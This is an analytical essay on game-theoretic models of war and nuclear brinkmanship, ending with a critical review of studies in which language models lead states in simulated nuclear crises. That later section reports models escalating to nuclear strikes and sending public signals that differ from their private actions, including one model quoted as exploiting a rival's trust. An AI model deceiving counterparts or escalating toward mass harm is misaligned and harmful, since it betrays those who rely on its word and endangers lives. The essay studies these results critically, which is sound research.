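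The result requires that neither side enjoys gambling and that the states can divide what they are fighting over. Some disputes look indivisible, such as the disagreement over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or concessions on other matters to a deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. When such deals are impossible, the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the nature of the issue.

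Many familiar explanations of war, such as the lack of a world government or both sides' expectation of gaining from fighting, don't explain why states turned down a settlement that was better for both. Fearon found two explanations convincing: states have private information that they may misrepresent, and they cannot always commit to keeping an agreement.

### Private information and the incentive to bluff

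Suppose A can seize part of the territory, and B must then accept the loss or fight. If A knows B's costs, it takes 0.7 and B accepts. Now suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is resolved, with war costs of 0.1, and a 60% chance that B is reluctant, with costs of 0.3. A reluctant B expects 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 from war, so it would let A take 0.9.

| A takes | Resolved B | Reluctant B | A's expected payoff | Risk of war |
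|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.70 | 0% |
| 0.9 | Fights | Accepts | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 | 40% |

A does better on average by taking 0.9, although this carries a 40% risk of a war that both sides would like to avoid.

B could announce that it will fight, but this is cheap talk, and a reluctant B would say the same to keep 0.3 instead of 0.1. Fearon proves that in this kind of game, if A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says and the risk of war stays the same. A can learn more from costly signals, though some, such as tying one's hands, make war more likely.

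In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was true, but German leaders knew Russia would have had reason to give it even if it were false.

States can also fail to reach a deal because they hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Russia might have conceded more if it had known how good the Japanese army was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to succeed.

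Fearon doubted that private information explained every disagreement about strength. If it did, leaders facing a tough bargaining position should sometimes have concluded that the opponent's army was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, though leaders often revised their views of an opponent's resolve. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that explanations based on private information often account poorly for long wars. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, list Europe in 1939 among the cases that these explanations fit poorly.

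### When power is about to shift

War can also break out between states that know everything about each other. Suppose the territory is worth 1 in each of two years, and a war decides who owns it for both years but reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A has a 30% chance of winning this year, but its army is growing, so its chance will be 90% next year.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If B waits, it will expect nothing from a war next year (0.1 − 0.1 = 0), so A will be able to demand the whole territory. Even if A lets B have everything this year, B gets only 1 in total. B therefore attacks, and A expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5.

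Both would prefer an agreement that gives B 70% of the territory each year, for totals of 1.4 for B and 0.6 for A. But next year A could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would not settle for 0.3, and B knows this. A's promise of restraint is sincere in that A would bind itself now if it could.

A much smaller shift is enough if the states bargain every year forever, as in Fearon's version. Suppose they value each year's payoff at 90% of the previous year's, and A's chance of winning a war will rise from 60% to 70% after one year. With the same war cost, B expects 3.9 from attacking now and at most 3.61 from peace.

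B fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, whether or not it also expects A to attack. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay restrained in the Balkans. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia, so the shift in power probably made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself.

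Territory can create the same problem when it is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. One main reason was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. A rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving up part of its new strength, and European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains.

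An advantage from striking first also makes promises hard to keep. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first but only 0.4 if B did. A needs at least 0.6 of the territory to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 0.5, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubted that any real crisis had been this extreme, but smaller advantages also narrow the range of agreements that would hold.

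### Brinkmanship

Nuclear weapons make war so costly that the bargaining range should be enormous. They also make threats hard to believe, because a state that started a nuclear war against an opponent able to retaliate would destroy itself. Schelling argued that a state can still credibly threaten to raise the risk of a war that neither side would choose. In brinkmanship, each side presses the other by raising this shared risk, which neither fully controls.

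Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, measures a state's resolve by the largest risk of disaster it would run if doing so made it certain to prevail. If winning is worth w, backing down costs s and disaster costs d, that limit is

R = (w + s) / (w + d).

A challenger that gains 1 if it wins, loses 9 in a disaster and gets 0 if it backs down has a limit of 1/10, or 10%. A defender that gains 2 if it wins and loses 8 in a disaster has a limit of 2/10, or 20%. The table shows each side's expected payoff from continuing if the other side would then give way.

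| Risk of disaster | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 15% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 25% | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The defender can credibly threaten to create a 15% risk of disaster because it prefers that risk to backing down, and the threat works because the challenger would rather yield than face it. A 5% risk would not move the challenger, and the defender would not carry out a threat to create a 25% risk. A threat of certain disaster would be the least credible. Part of the danger also has to come from events outside the defender's control, such as accidents or misunderstood orders among forces on alert, because otherwise the challenger could count on the defender to stop in time.

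In Powell's model, crises occur only when the two sides are uncertain which of them has the higher limit. If they knew, the challenger would never start a crisis, because it would eventually have to back down.

Suppose the challenger thinks there is a 70% chance that the defender will yield when the risk of disaster reaches 4%, and a 30% chance that it will hold out until the risk reaches 20%. The challenger can raise the risk to 4% and back down if the defender does not yield. It gains an average of 0.60 if the defender yields and loses 0.36 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.31. The challenger therefore starts the crisis, even though there is a 30% chance that it will run a 4% risk of disaster and gain nothing.

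Powell compares a crisis in which neither side knows the other's limit to an auction in which both bidders pay the loser's bid. Each side decides how much risk to accept, and both run the risk at which the first one quits. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be above or below 10%. A state whose own limit is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept 10% for certain victory, but holding out a little longer only slightly improves its chance of winning.

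The danger is greatest when it is unclear which side is more resolute. A state does better if its opponent thinks it is resolute, so it has a reason to bluff. But it can't keep up a bluff with words alone, because the opponent watches how much risk the state will accept.

The model does not require leaders to enjoy taking risks. Powell cites Marc Trachtenberg's finding that American officials in the Cuban missile crisis believed war could come without either side choosing it, yet accepted some risk of nuclear war and deliberately used that risk to influence the Soviets.

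Standard models of brinkmanship leave out conventional military strength. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds a trade-off in which using more force makes a state stronger but also raises the risk of escalation. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can manage this trade-off if it has a limited conventional option that would succeed without escalating to a level it wants to avoid.

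### The secret alert of October 1969

In October 1969, President Richard Nixon tried to look more willing to escalate than he was. Burr and Kimball (2015) describe how he and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, hoped to frighten North Vietnam and its Soviet ally into concessions that would end the Vietnam War. Kissinger later explained, in poker terms, that they would push so many chips into the pot that the other side would think they "might be crazy". In July, Nixon had warned Hanoi that he would take "measures of great consequence and force" unless talks made progress by 1 November. His staff planned a bombing and mining campaign, and a September paper included options for using nuclear weapons. Nixon dropped the campaign in October, partly because of the antiwar protests planned for that autumn, and ordered a worldwide nuclear alert instead.

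The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. Bombers stood ready on the ground, and in the last days some carried nuclear weapons over eastern Alaska. The Navy moved warships and shadowed Soviet merchant ships bound for North Vietnam. The order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), called for actions that were "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, report that the White House also wanted to hide the alert from the American public and allies, and that the senior commanders carrying it out did not know its purpose.

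The available evidence suggests the bluff failed. The Soviet navy noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, but on 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests Moscow may not have cared, may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed, or may not have noticed the alert.

Theory helps explain the failure. Because the alert was secret, Nixon would face no audience cost if he did nothing afterwards. Putting the forces on alert cost something, but not enough to stop a president who had no intention of escalating, as Nixon showed. An action designed not to seem threatening is also weak evidence that the leader who ordered it is willing to start a nuclear war.

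The alert created some real danger, not all of it planned. The alert was due to overlap with a worldwide exercise in which officials practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. American intelligence officials feared that the Soviets would intercept a practice message about a nuclear strike while watching real bombers prepare, so the Pentagon reduced the exercise to the Washington area. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003), officials also resisted or ignored some of the president's orders, while commanders carried out others more vigorously than intended because doing so suited their own organisations.

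Even the purpose of the alert is uncertain. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that State Department historians with access to the full classified record could not determine it. Nixon may have been pressuring Moscow over Vietnam or trying to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, wrote in his diary during the alert that Kissinger was sending signals to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnamese, which favours the first explanation. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote afterwards that the operation's success was difficult to measure because its objectives were unknown.

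### Crises that never happen

A successful bluff is easier to miss than a failed one, which may leave records on both sides. If the opponent gives way, nobody learns whether the threat was real. Nixon's strategy drew on a doubtful success of this kind. He had been vice president under Eisenhower, who believed that a nuclear warning passed to China through India's prime minister had helped end the Korean War. When State Department officials searched the files in 1965, they found only vague messages that could be read as such a warning. Burr and Kimball think other considerations mattered far more to Mao.

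Crises that happen are also an unrepresentative sample of possible disputes. Fearon applied this point to deterrence in 2002. Among 100 possible disputes, for example, the defender might look strong in 80 and weak in 20. Challengers avoid most of the strong-looking defenders, and only the most determined challengers confront the rest.

| | Possible disputes | Actual crises | Crises the defender wins |
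|---|---|---|---|
| Defender looks strong | 80 | 4 | 2 |
| Defender looks weak | 20 | 15 | 8 |

Of the strong-looking defenders, 95% avoided a challenge, compared with 25% of the others. Someone who studied only the 19 crises would miss this difference and conclude that looking strong has no effect, since both groups of defenders won about half. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists selection effects among the main difficulties in studying nuclear crises, along with choosing cases and working out what would otherwise have happened.

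The best remedy is to include disputes that could have become crises but did not, as studies of reputation do by counting how often each country faces new challenges. Researchers can also include the decision to start a crisis in their statistical models, as they have done to estimate audience costs. Both methods depend on assumptions about the missing cases, and neither can be used to determine whether a particular leader who prevailed was bluffing.

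### Beliefs about unexpected moves

Crisis models often have many equilibria, and what players do in equilibrium can depend on how they would interpret moves that nobody makes. Suppose both resolved and reluctant states are expected to respond to border incidents with a protest, but one state mobilises some of its troops instead. Its rival can't use Bayes' rule to infer which type it faces, because neither type was expected to mobilise. Protesting is an equilibrium for both types if the rival would take mobilisation as a sign of panic and stand firm, but not if it would take it as a sign of resolve and concede, because both types would then rather mobilise.

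A modeller who can choose these beliefs freely can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Ruling out implausible beliefs, as in the earlier example of troops at the border, narrows the choice. It is safer to rely on results that hold across many equilibria. Fearon's conclusion about cheap talk is fairly strong because it holds in every equilibrium in which A does not randomise. It still depends on the rules of the game, in which A makes a single demand and B cannot make a counteroffer.

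### Disagreement about the game

The two sides may not agree on what game they are playing. In the 1970s, Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied misperception, contrasted two views of conflict. In one, the opponent is an aggressor looking for weakness, and a firm threat deters it. In the other, the opponent arms because it is afraid, and the same threat confirms its fears and leads it to arm further. A government that treats a frightened opponent as an aggressor can therefore cause the hostility it expected.

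Signals can be misunderstood even when both sides see the same action. The Soviets could have read the 1969 alert as pressure over Vietnam, a warning about China, or an exercise. Analysts usually model such confusion by treating each view of the situation as a type with a probability. This works if the players have thought of all the possibilities and roughly agree on how likely each was at the start, so it fails for an interpretation that never occurred to the sender. Until there is a better theory, analysts can at least check whether a planned threat would still help if the opponent were frightened rather than aggressive.

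### Several audiences

Many models have one sender and one receiver, but allies, voters and other rivals also hear a government's threats. In July 1914, the German chancellor hid how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans because he did not want the British public or Germany's Social Democrats to see Germany as the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. According to Fearon, this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

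A model with only one receiver would represent the chancellor's silence as a message to Britain and leave out his domestic reasons for it. The 1969 alert was also meant for more than one audience. Sagan and Suri describe it as a signal to both Moscow and Hanoi, while the White House tried to hide it from Americans.

Adding audiences to a model can change whether statements are credible. Suppose a believed threat wins a concession worth 8 to a resolved government and 4 to a reluctant one, but an ally who hears the threat withdraws support worth 5 to either. If the threat is private, both types make it and the rival learns nothing. If it is public, only the resolved government gains by making it, so the rival can believe it. In real crises, it is hard to know which audiences are listening and what each could do in response.

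### Commitments that form during a crisis

Powell's model holds the payoffs fixed throughout a crisis because letting them change makes the game much harder to analyse. In real crises, the payoff from backing down falls as troops move and leaders make speeches. By the time Britain gave its stronger warning in 1914, diplomatic and military steps had already made it harder for Austria and Germany to retreat.

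The effect on brinkmanship can be large. In the earlier example, the challenger's limit was 10% when it could back down without penalty. If the penalty rises to 1, its limit rises to (1 + 1) / (1 + 9) = 20%, so a threat of a 15% risk that would have made it yield in the first week could fail in the second. If the defender's penalty for backing down rises to 2, its limit rises from 20% to 40%. The defender is still more resolute, but it now has to threaten a risk of more than 20% to prevail.

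In Fearon's audience-cost model, the penalty for retreating can rise, but both sides know how it will rise. The model does not cover leaders who commit themselves by accident, or who discover only later that a mobilisation cannot easily be reversed.

### Faster and automated decisions

In theory, faster escalation is not necessarily more dangerous. Powell cites Barry Nalebuff's result that if the risk rises more steeply over time, states quit sooner and the total risk they run stays the same. This assumes that leaders can still stop when they reach their limits. If automated systems raised the risk from 5% to 15% before anyone could respond, the challenger in the original example would exceed its limit of 10% before it could quit.

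Human decisions can already be dangerously rushed. In November 1979, American early-warning computers falsely indicated that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. According to IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from calling President Carter to recommend retaliation.

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a conventional war between nuclear powers as having the same chance of turning nuclear by accident at every moment it lasts. Automated or decentralised launch decisions raise that chance. Evenly matched wars last longer, so they are more dangerous than one-sided ones. This gives states a reason to act quickly and with overwhelming force, which Schram thinks helps explain the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956.

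More shared risk can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender values a territory at 20, loses 1 for each month of fighting, and would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange. An evenly matched war lasts about five months. If the chance of an accidental exchange is 1% a month, the defender will fight when its chance of winning a conventional war is at least 50%. If automation raises the monthly risk to 2%, that threshold rises to 67%. A defender that was only just strong enough before would now give in, and a challenger who knew this could exploit it.

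The same automation makes war worse for the challenger, so the overall effect on deterrence depends on which side's reluctance to fight matters more. Schram finds that extra risk tends to help deterrence when both sides value the territory highly and to hurt it when neither does. Schram assumes that short wars are safer and leaves to future research the case in which rapid decisions themselves make escalation more likely.

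## Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Historians seldom know what both sides of a crisis were privately planning, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war that would show which threats were real. Simulations with language models can produce many crises, each with a written record of the players' reasoning. Payne ran such simulations in early 2026 and found that the models often used nuclear weapons and often acted differently from what they had announced. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results, and about whether the models or the rules of the game caused the escalation.

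### Two experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries, with each model choosing its country's moves from a fixed list. They tested five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4. All five escalated in some form and tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The escalation was hard to predict, and some models produced justifications based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

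*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people. In an early version of the study, 107 national security experts played a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario.

The models in both experiments are long out of date, but the second design is still useful because people and models played the same game. Payne's experiment had no human players, but it followed the same opponents over many turns, which gave them time to build and exploit reputations.

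### Payne's nuclear game

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) noted that these were not the companies' top models at the time. All three are now well behind the best models.

Two fictional states, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, confront each other. One has more nuclear warheads and better technology, and the other has a much larger army. In each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, predicts the opponent's next move, and then publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which can differ from the signal. Both sides move at the same time.

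The actions form a ladder of 30 steps. The models received a description of each step, but not the number the game used to score it.

| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four steps from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration to a direct nuclear threat |
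| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Wider nuclear attacks |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities, and a final warning |
| 1000 | Full strategic nuclear war |

The side that takes the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces. At 125 and above, each action has a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushes it one to three steps higher. The acting side knows the escalation was unintended, but its opponent sees only the result.

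### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. Six of these ended well before the deadline. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
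|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. With a deadline, it became as aggressive as the other models. It reached 450 or higher one of the six times it played without a deadline and all eight times it played with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least that extreme would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, or somewhat more often after accounting for the game in which GPT-5.2 played both sides.

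Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but GPT-5.2 may have responded to the scenario descriptions rather than the deadlines. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. The open-ended games were about an alliance's credibility or the rise of a new power. The games with deadlines included one in which the model read that hesitating meant annihilation, and another in which defeat meant the end of its government and all options had to be considered.

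The rules also make escalation more attractive near a deadline. A side that is behind on the last turn will lose unless it gains territory, and its opponent has no later turn in which to retaliate. In a contest over minerals that gave everything to the side with more territory, GPT-5.2 reasoned on the final turn that it was behind and would have no chance to recover. It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. As in the chain store's twentieth town, neither side had any later rounds to consider. A real government would still face consequences after the deadline.

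### What "95%" measures

Reports of the study often quote a figure of 95%, but they differ on what it refers to. In the headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), it refers to nuclear signalling, but Payne, quoted in the same release, applies it to the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

In Payne's paper, at least one side reached nuclear signalling (125) in all 21 games, and both sides did in 20 of them (95%). At least one side reached tactical nuclear use (450) in 95% of games. In one exception, GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

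The second figure, 95% of games, counts every action scored at 450 or higher, including the threats at 850 and 950. Three times, a side made one of these threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The paper's counts also include actions that an accident had pushed up the ladder. A model may therefore have deliberately used a nuclear weapon in fewer than 20 games.

The next table counts players instead of games. Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

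| | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 850 or higher | Reached 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

By this count, 32 of the 42 players (76%) reached the level of tactical use.

Only one of the three cases of full nuclear war was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of the scenario in which each side feared a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose extreme actions short of full nuclear war (a final warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other), and accidents escalated them.

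### Signals that did not match actions

Payne counted a signal as matching if its score was within 50 points of the action.

| | Matched | Action higher than signal | Action lower than signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's reliability depended on how far it had escalated. When its action scored below 200, its signal matched 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, the action exceeded the signal 70% of the time, and above 500 it did so 60% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later.

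The measurement exaggerates this pattern. The steps at the bottom of the ladder are so few points apart that a state can announce limited sanctions (20), start exchanging artillery fire (60) and still count as having kept its word. Higher up, a state that announces it will move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead conducts a nuclear test (250) counts as having broken its word, though it went only one step further. Counting steps instead of points would make the comparison fairer.

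Some of the difference also comes from sorting the results by action. Suppose a model chose its signals and actions independently, and each was equally likely to be 175 or 850. Half of its high actions would exceed the signal, but none of its low ones would. The model would seem honest or cautious at low levels and treacherous at high ones, even though it had no strategy.

There are also few cases of high steps. Claude chose a step of 450 or higher only 12 times before the last turn of a game, and at most 14 times on last turns.

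### When is a mismatch a bluff?

Some of the mismatches were probably deliberate. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne quotes Claude reasoning that its rival expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation." This is good evidence that Claude meant to surprise its rival, but this kind of surprise is the opposite of bluffing. A bluffer tries to look more determined than it is, whereas Claude was hiding how far it would go, like a player in Kuhn's game who passes with the best card.

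The better candidates for bluffs are the cases in which a model announced a more severe action than it took, which made up 10.5% to 25.8% of signals, depending on the model. Even these were not necessarily bluffs. The model wrote its signal before choosing its action, so it could have intended to follow through and then chosen something milder. It could also have misjudged how severe a step on the ladder was, since it had to work this out from the descriptions.

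An accident can make a model's action exceed its signal even when the model chose what it signalled. In one turn, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised the recorded action to 1000. Payne uses this turn as his main example of deception by GPT-5.2. The jump to 1000 surprised Gemini because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it signalled in earlier turns. There is no clear evidence that GPT-5.2 had planned those earlier turns to mislead Gemini.

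Accidents occurred on 46 turns. The table's percentages imply that across all three models, about 105 actions were higher than the signal. If the table uses the recorded actions, as Payne's example does, accidents could account for more than 40% of those cases. Accidents also affected the models' reputations, because the game reminded each player of large gaps between what its opponent had said and done. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so.

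The timing of the signals makes them even harder to interpret. A player saw its opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the action. A false signal therefore could not influence how the opponent responded to the action it described, and could affect only later turns, when the opponent already knew it was false. A model might still have sent one believing that the opponent would see it before the action, which would show an intention to mislead but not an effective bluff.

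Comparing an agent's private plan with its announcement, as Shi and colleagues did, would help to rule out changes of mind. Payne did not ask the models for such a plan. They had to explain how their actions related to their predictions of the opponent's actions, but not how their actions related to their own signals. The models also gave reasons for each signal, and Payne has published the results, so other researchers could search those reasons for signs that a model intended to mislead.

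### Why threats seemed to fail

The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that." The opponent moved down the ladder on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often did not follow through, while Claude made 34 and was more likely to carry them out. Yet opponents moved down about equally often, after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's.

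Nuclear actions were no better at making opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of actions at the level of nuclear signalling or higher. After tactical nuclear use, they did so 18% of the time according to Payne's main text, but 14% (4 of 28 cases) according to an appendix. Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

The figures for conditional threats do not establish this, because the remaining 73% includes opponents who stayed where they were. If a state warns its rival not to advance further and the rival holds its position, the threat has worked, but it counts as a failure here. A threat meant to deter needs a different test from one meant to make an opponent retreat.

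The count also lacks a comparison with turns in which nobody made a threat. A rate of 27% would suggest that threats helped if opponents would have moved down 15% of the time anyway, but that threats made matters worse if they would have done so 35% of the time. GPT-5.2 made a threat in most of its turns, which leaves few turns for this comparison.

Payne found it alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of decisions.

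The rules made concessions almost pointless, however. A state that conceded would lose territory to any opponent that did not concede at least as much, and it could not obtain a settlement in return. One side's gain was the other's loss, so the states had no bargaining range of the kind Fearon describes. In the scenarios, several players also faced warnings that backing down would lose them their allies or invite new challenges. A model that never concedes under these conditions might still concede if that could bring peace.

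Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict, citing a single game in which two copies of Claude trusted each other's threats and finished in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other equally credible but played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

### Where does the escalation come from?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts discuss how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. A model could therefore learn from these public statements without learning that they are partly bluff.

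This is plausible, but it does not explain why models presumably trained on much of the same literature behaved so differently. Within 16 turns of the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini had escalated to a threat to destroy cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne suspects that later training, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat was close, though only OpenAI could check this directly.

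League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, attribute escalation to the way the game is set up. They had AI players lead two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked. There were some nuclear demonstrations, but no war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players started using nuclear weapons.

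Each version ran only a few times, so the difference could be due to chance. The game also differs from Payne's in more than one way.

| | Players set their own goals | The game gives a player a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players describe their own moves | League and Dawson: no war | League and Dawson: nuclear use |
| Players choose from a list | Neither study | Payne: nuclear use in most games |

Payne did not state an overall objective, but each game had an aggressor that was meant to press for advantage, and several scenarios made clear what counted as winning. If players escalate because of their goals, giving them a list of moves should make little difference. If a list that contains many kinds of nuclear attack encourages players to use them, players given that list should escalate even when they set their own goals. Running the games missing from the table would help to separate these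 explanations.

League and Dawson's results suggest that whether a model escalates depends on its circumstances, not just its training. Payne found that different models behaved differently under the same rules, which suggests that the rules aren't all that matters either. Most likely, a goal or a deadline gives a model a reason to escalate, and its training affects how strong that reason has to be.

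Other games have had calmer results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations with AI models in which nuclear strikes were usually limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. In Payne's game, every match between different models had a winner, as one would expect when the rules let a side win outright by escalating.

People might also escalate in such a game. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites research by Emery in which computer-assisted wargames led to more rational play but also to more nuclear use. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Emery's explanation is that abstract games hide war's ethical and human consequences. Payne's experiment had no human players, so it cannot show how much of the escalation is specific to language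 models.

### Can a model stand in for a leader?

Games between models provide evidence about models, and Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat such games as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, and think much of its value lies in the discussion afterwards, when players explain their decisions.

*Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that people bring grudges, friendships and patchy memories to a game, as leaders do to a crisis. Even a well-informed official knows far less than a language model, so the model's broader knowledge can make it a worse substitute for that official. Cohen doubts that models will ever play as human experts do.

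A prompt can give a leader grudges and gaps in knowledge, but the model may exaggerate or ignore them. In Payne's game, one state had a leader described as unpredictable and dramatic, and models playing that leader sometimes called their own unpredictability a strategic asset. They may have been reasoning about strategy or repeating the description. Payne found that each model kept its general style when playing either leader, which suggests that the description doesn't fully explain their behavior.

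A model would also need to do more than match people on average, because a crisis can depend on an unusual leader. Suppose 5% of leaders would start a war in some situation. A model that always imitated the typical leader would never start one, and a government relying on it would miss the danger. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews studies in which models reproduce the overall pattern of human choices, and others in which more capable models become less varied.

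Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that nobody should use wargames run with language models to inform policy or crisis decisions without an auditable safety case, a documented argument for safety that outsiders can check. They especially worry about open-ended games in which a model's words determine both what a player attempts and what happens next. They warn of "decision laundering" and of models that escalate the crisis through their rulings as referee. Payne's game avoids a biased referee because fixed rules determine the results, though those rules have their own bias.

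Matlin and Riedl do support using wargames to find weaknesses in models that might influence real decisions. Part of Payne's case for the research is similar. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, but armed forces already use AI to support decisions, and a model that seems restrained in one situation may be aggressive in another. League and Dawson expect people and AI systems to make future decisions together, so they want to study both.

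Payne also hopes to use models to learn about crises between people. Models can play thousands of games, which would be too expensive with human experts, and their behaviour might suggest new ideas about deterrence. Payne says researchers must first establish where the models reason like people and where they do not. Nobody has yet made that comparison for this game, so the 21 games are a better argument for studying the models than for using them as substitutes for leaders.

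### Experiments that would help

League and Dawson propose to start with one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and to vary separately whether players have a set goal and whether they choose from a list. They think a few hundred games would be enough. If half the games in a condition end in nuclear use, the margin of error for that share would be about 21 percentage points either way with 21 games, and about 7 with 200. More games would make the estimate more precise, but would not remove a bias that affects the model's choices in every game.

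The same method could separate the effects of deadlines from those of scenarios. Researchers could run both the minerals contest and the alliance scenario with and without a time limit. They could also continue the game after the deadline, so that a last-minute nuclear strike has consequences. If GPT-5.2 still became aggressive, the time limit itself would be a more convincing cause. If it did not, its earlier behaviour would look like a sensible response to a game that was about to end.

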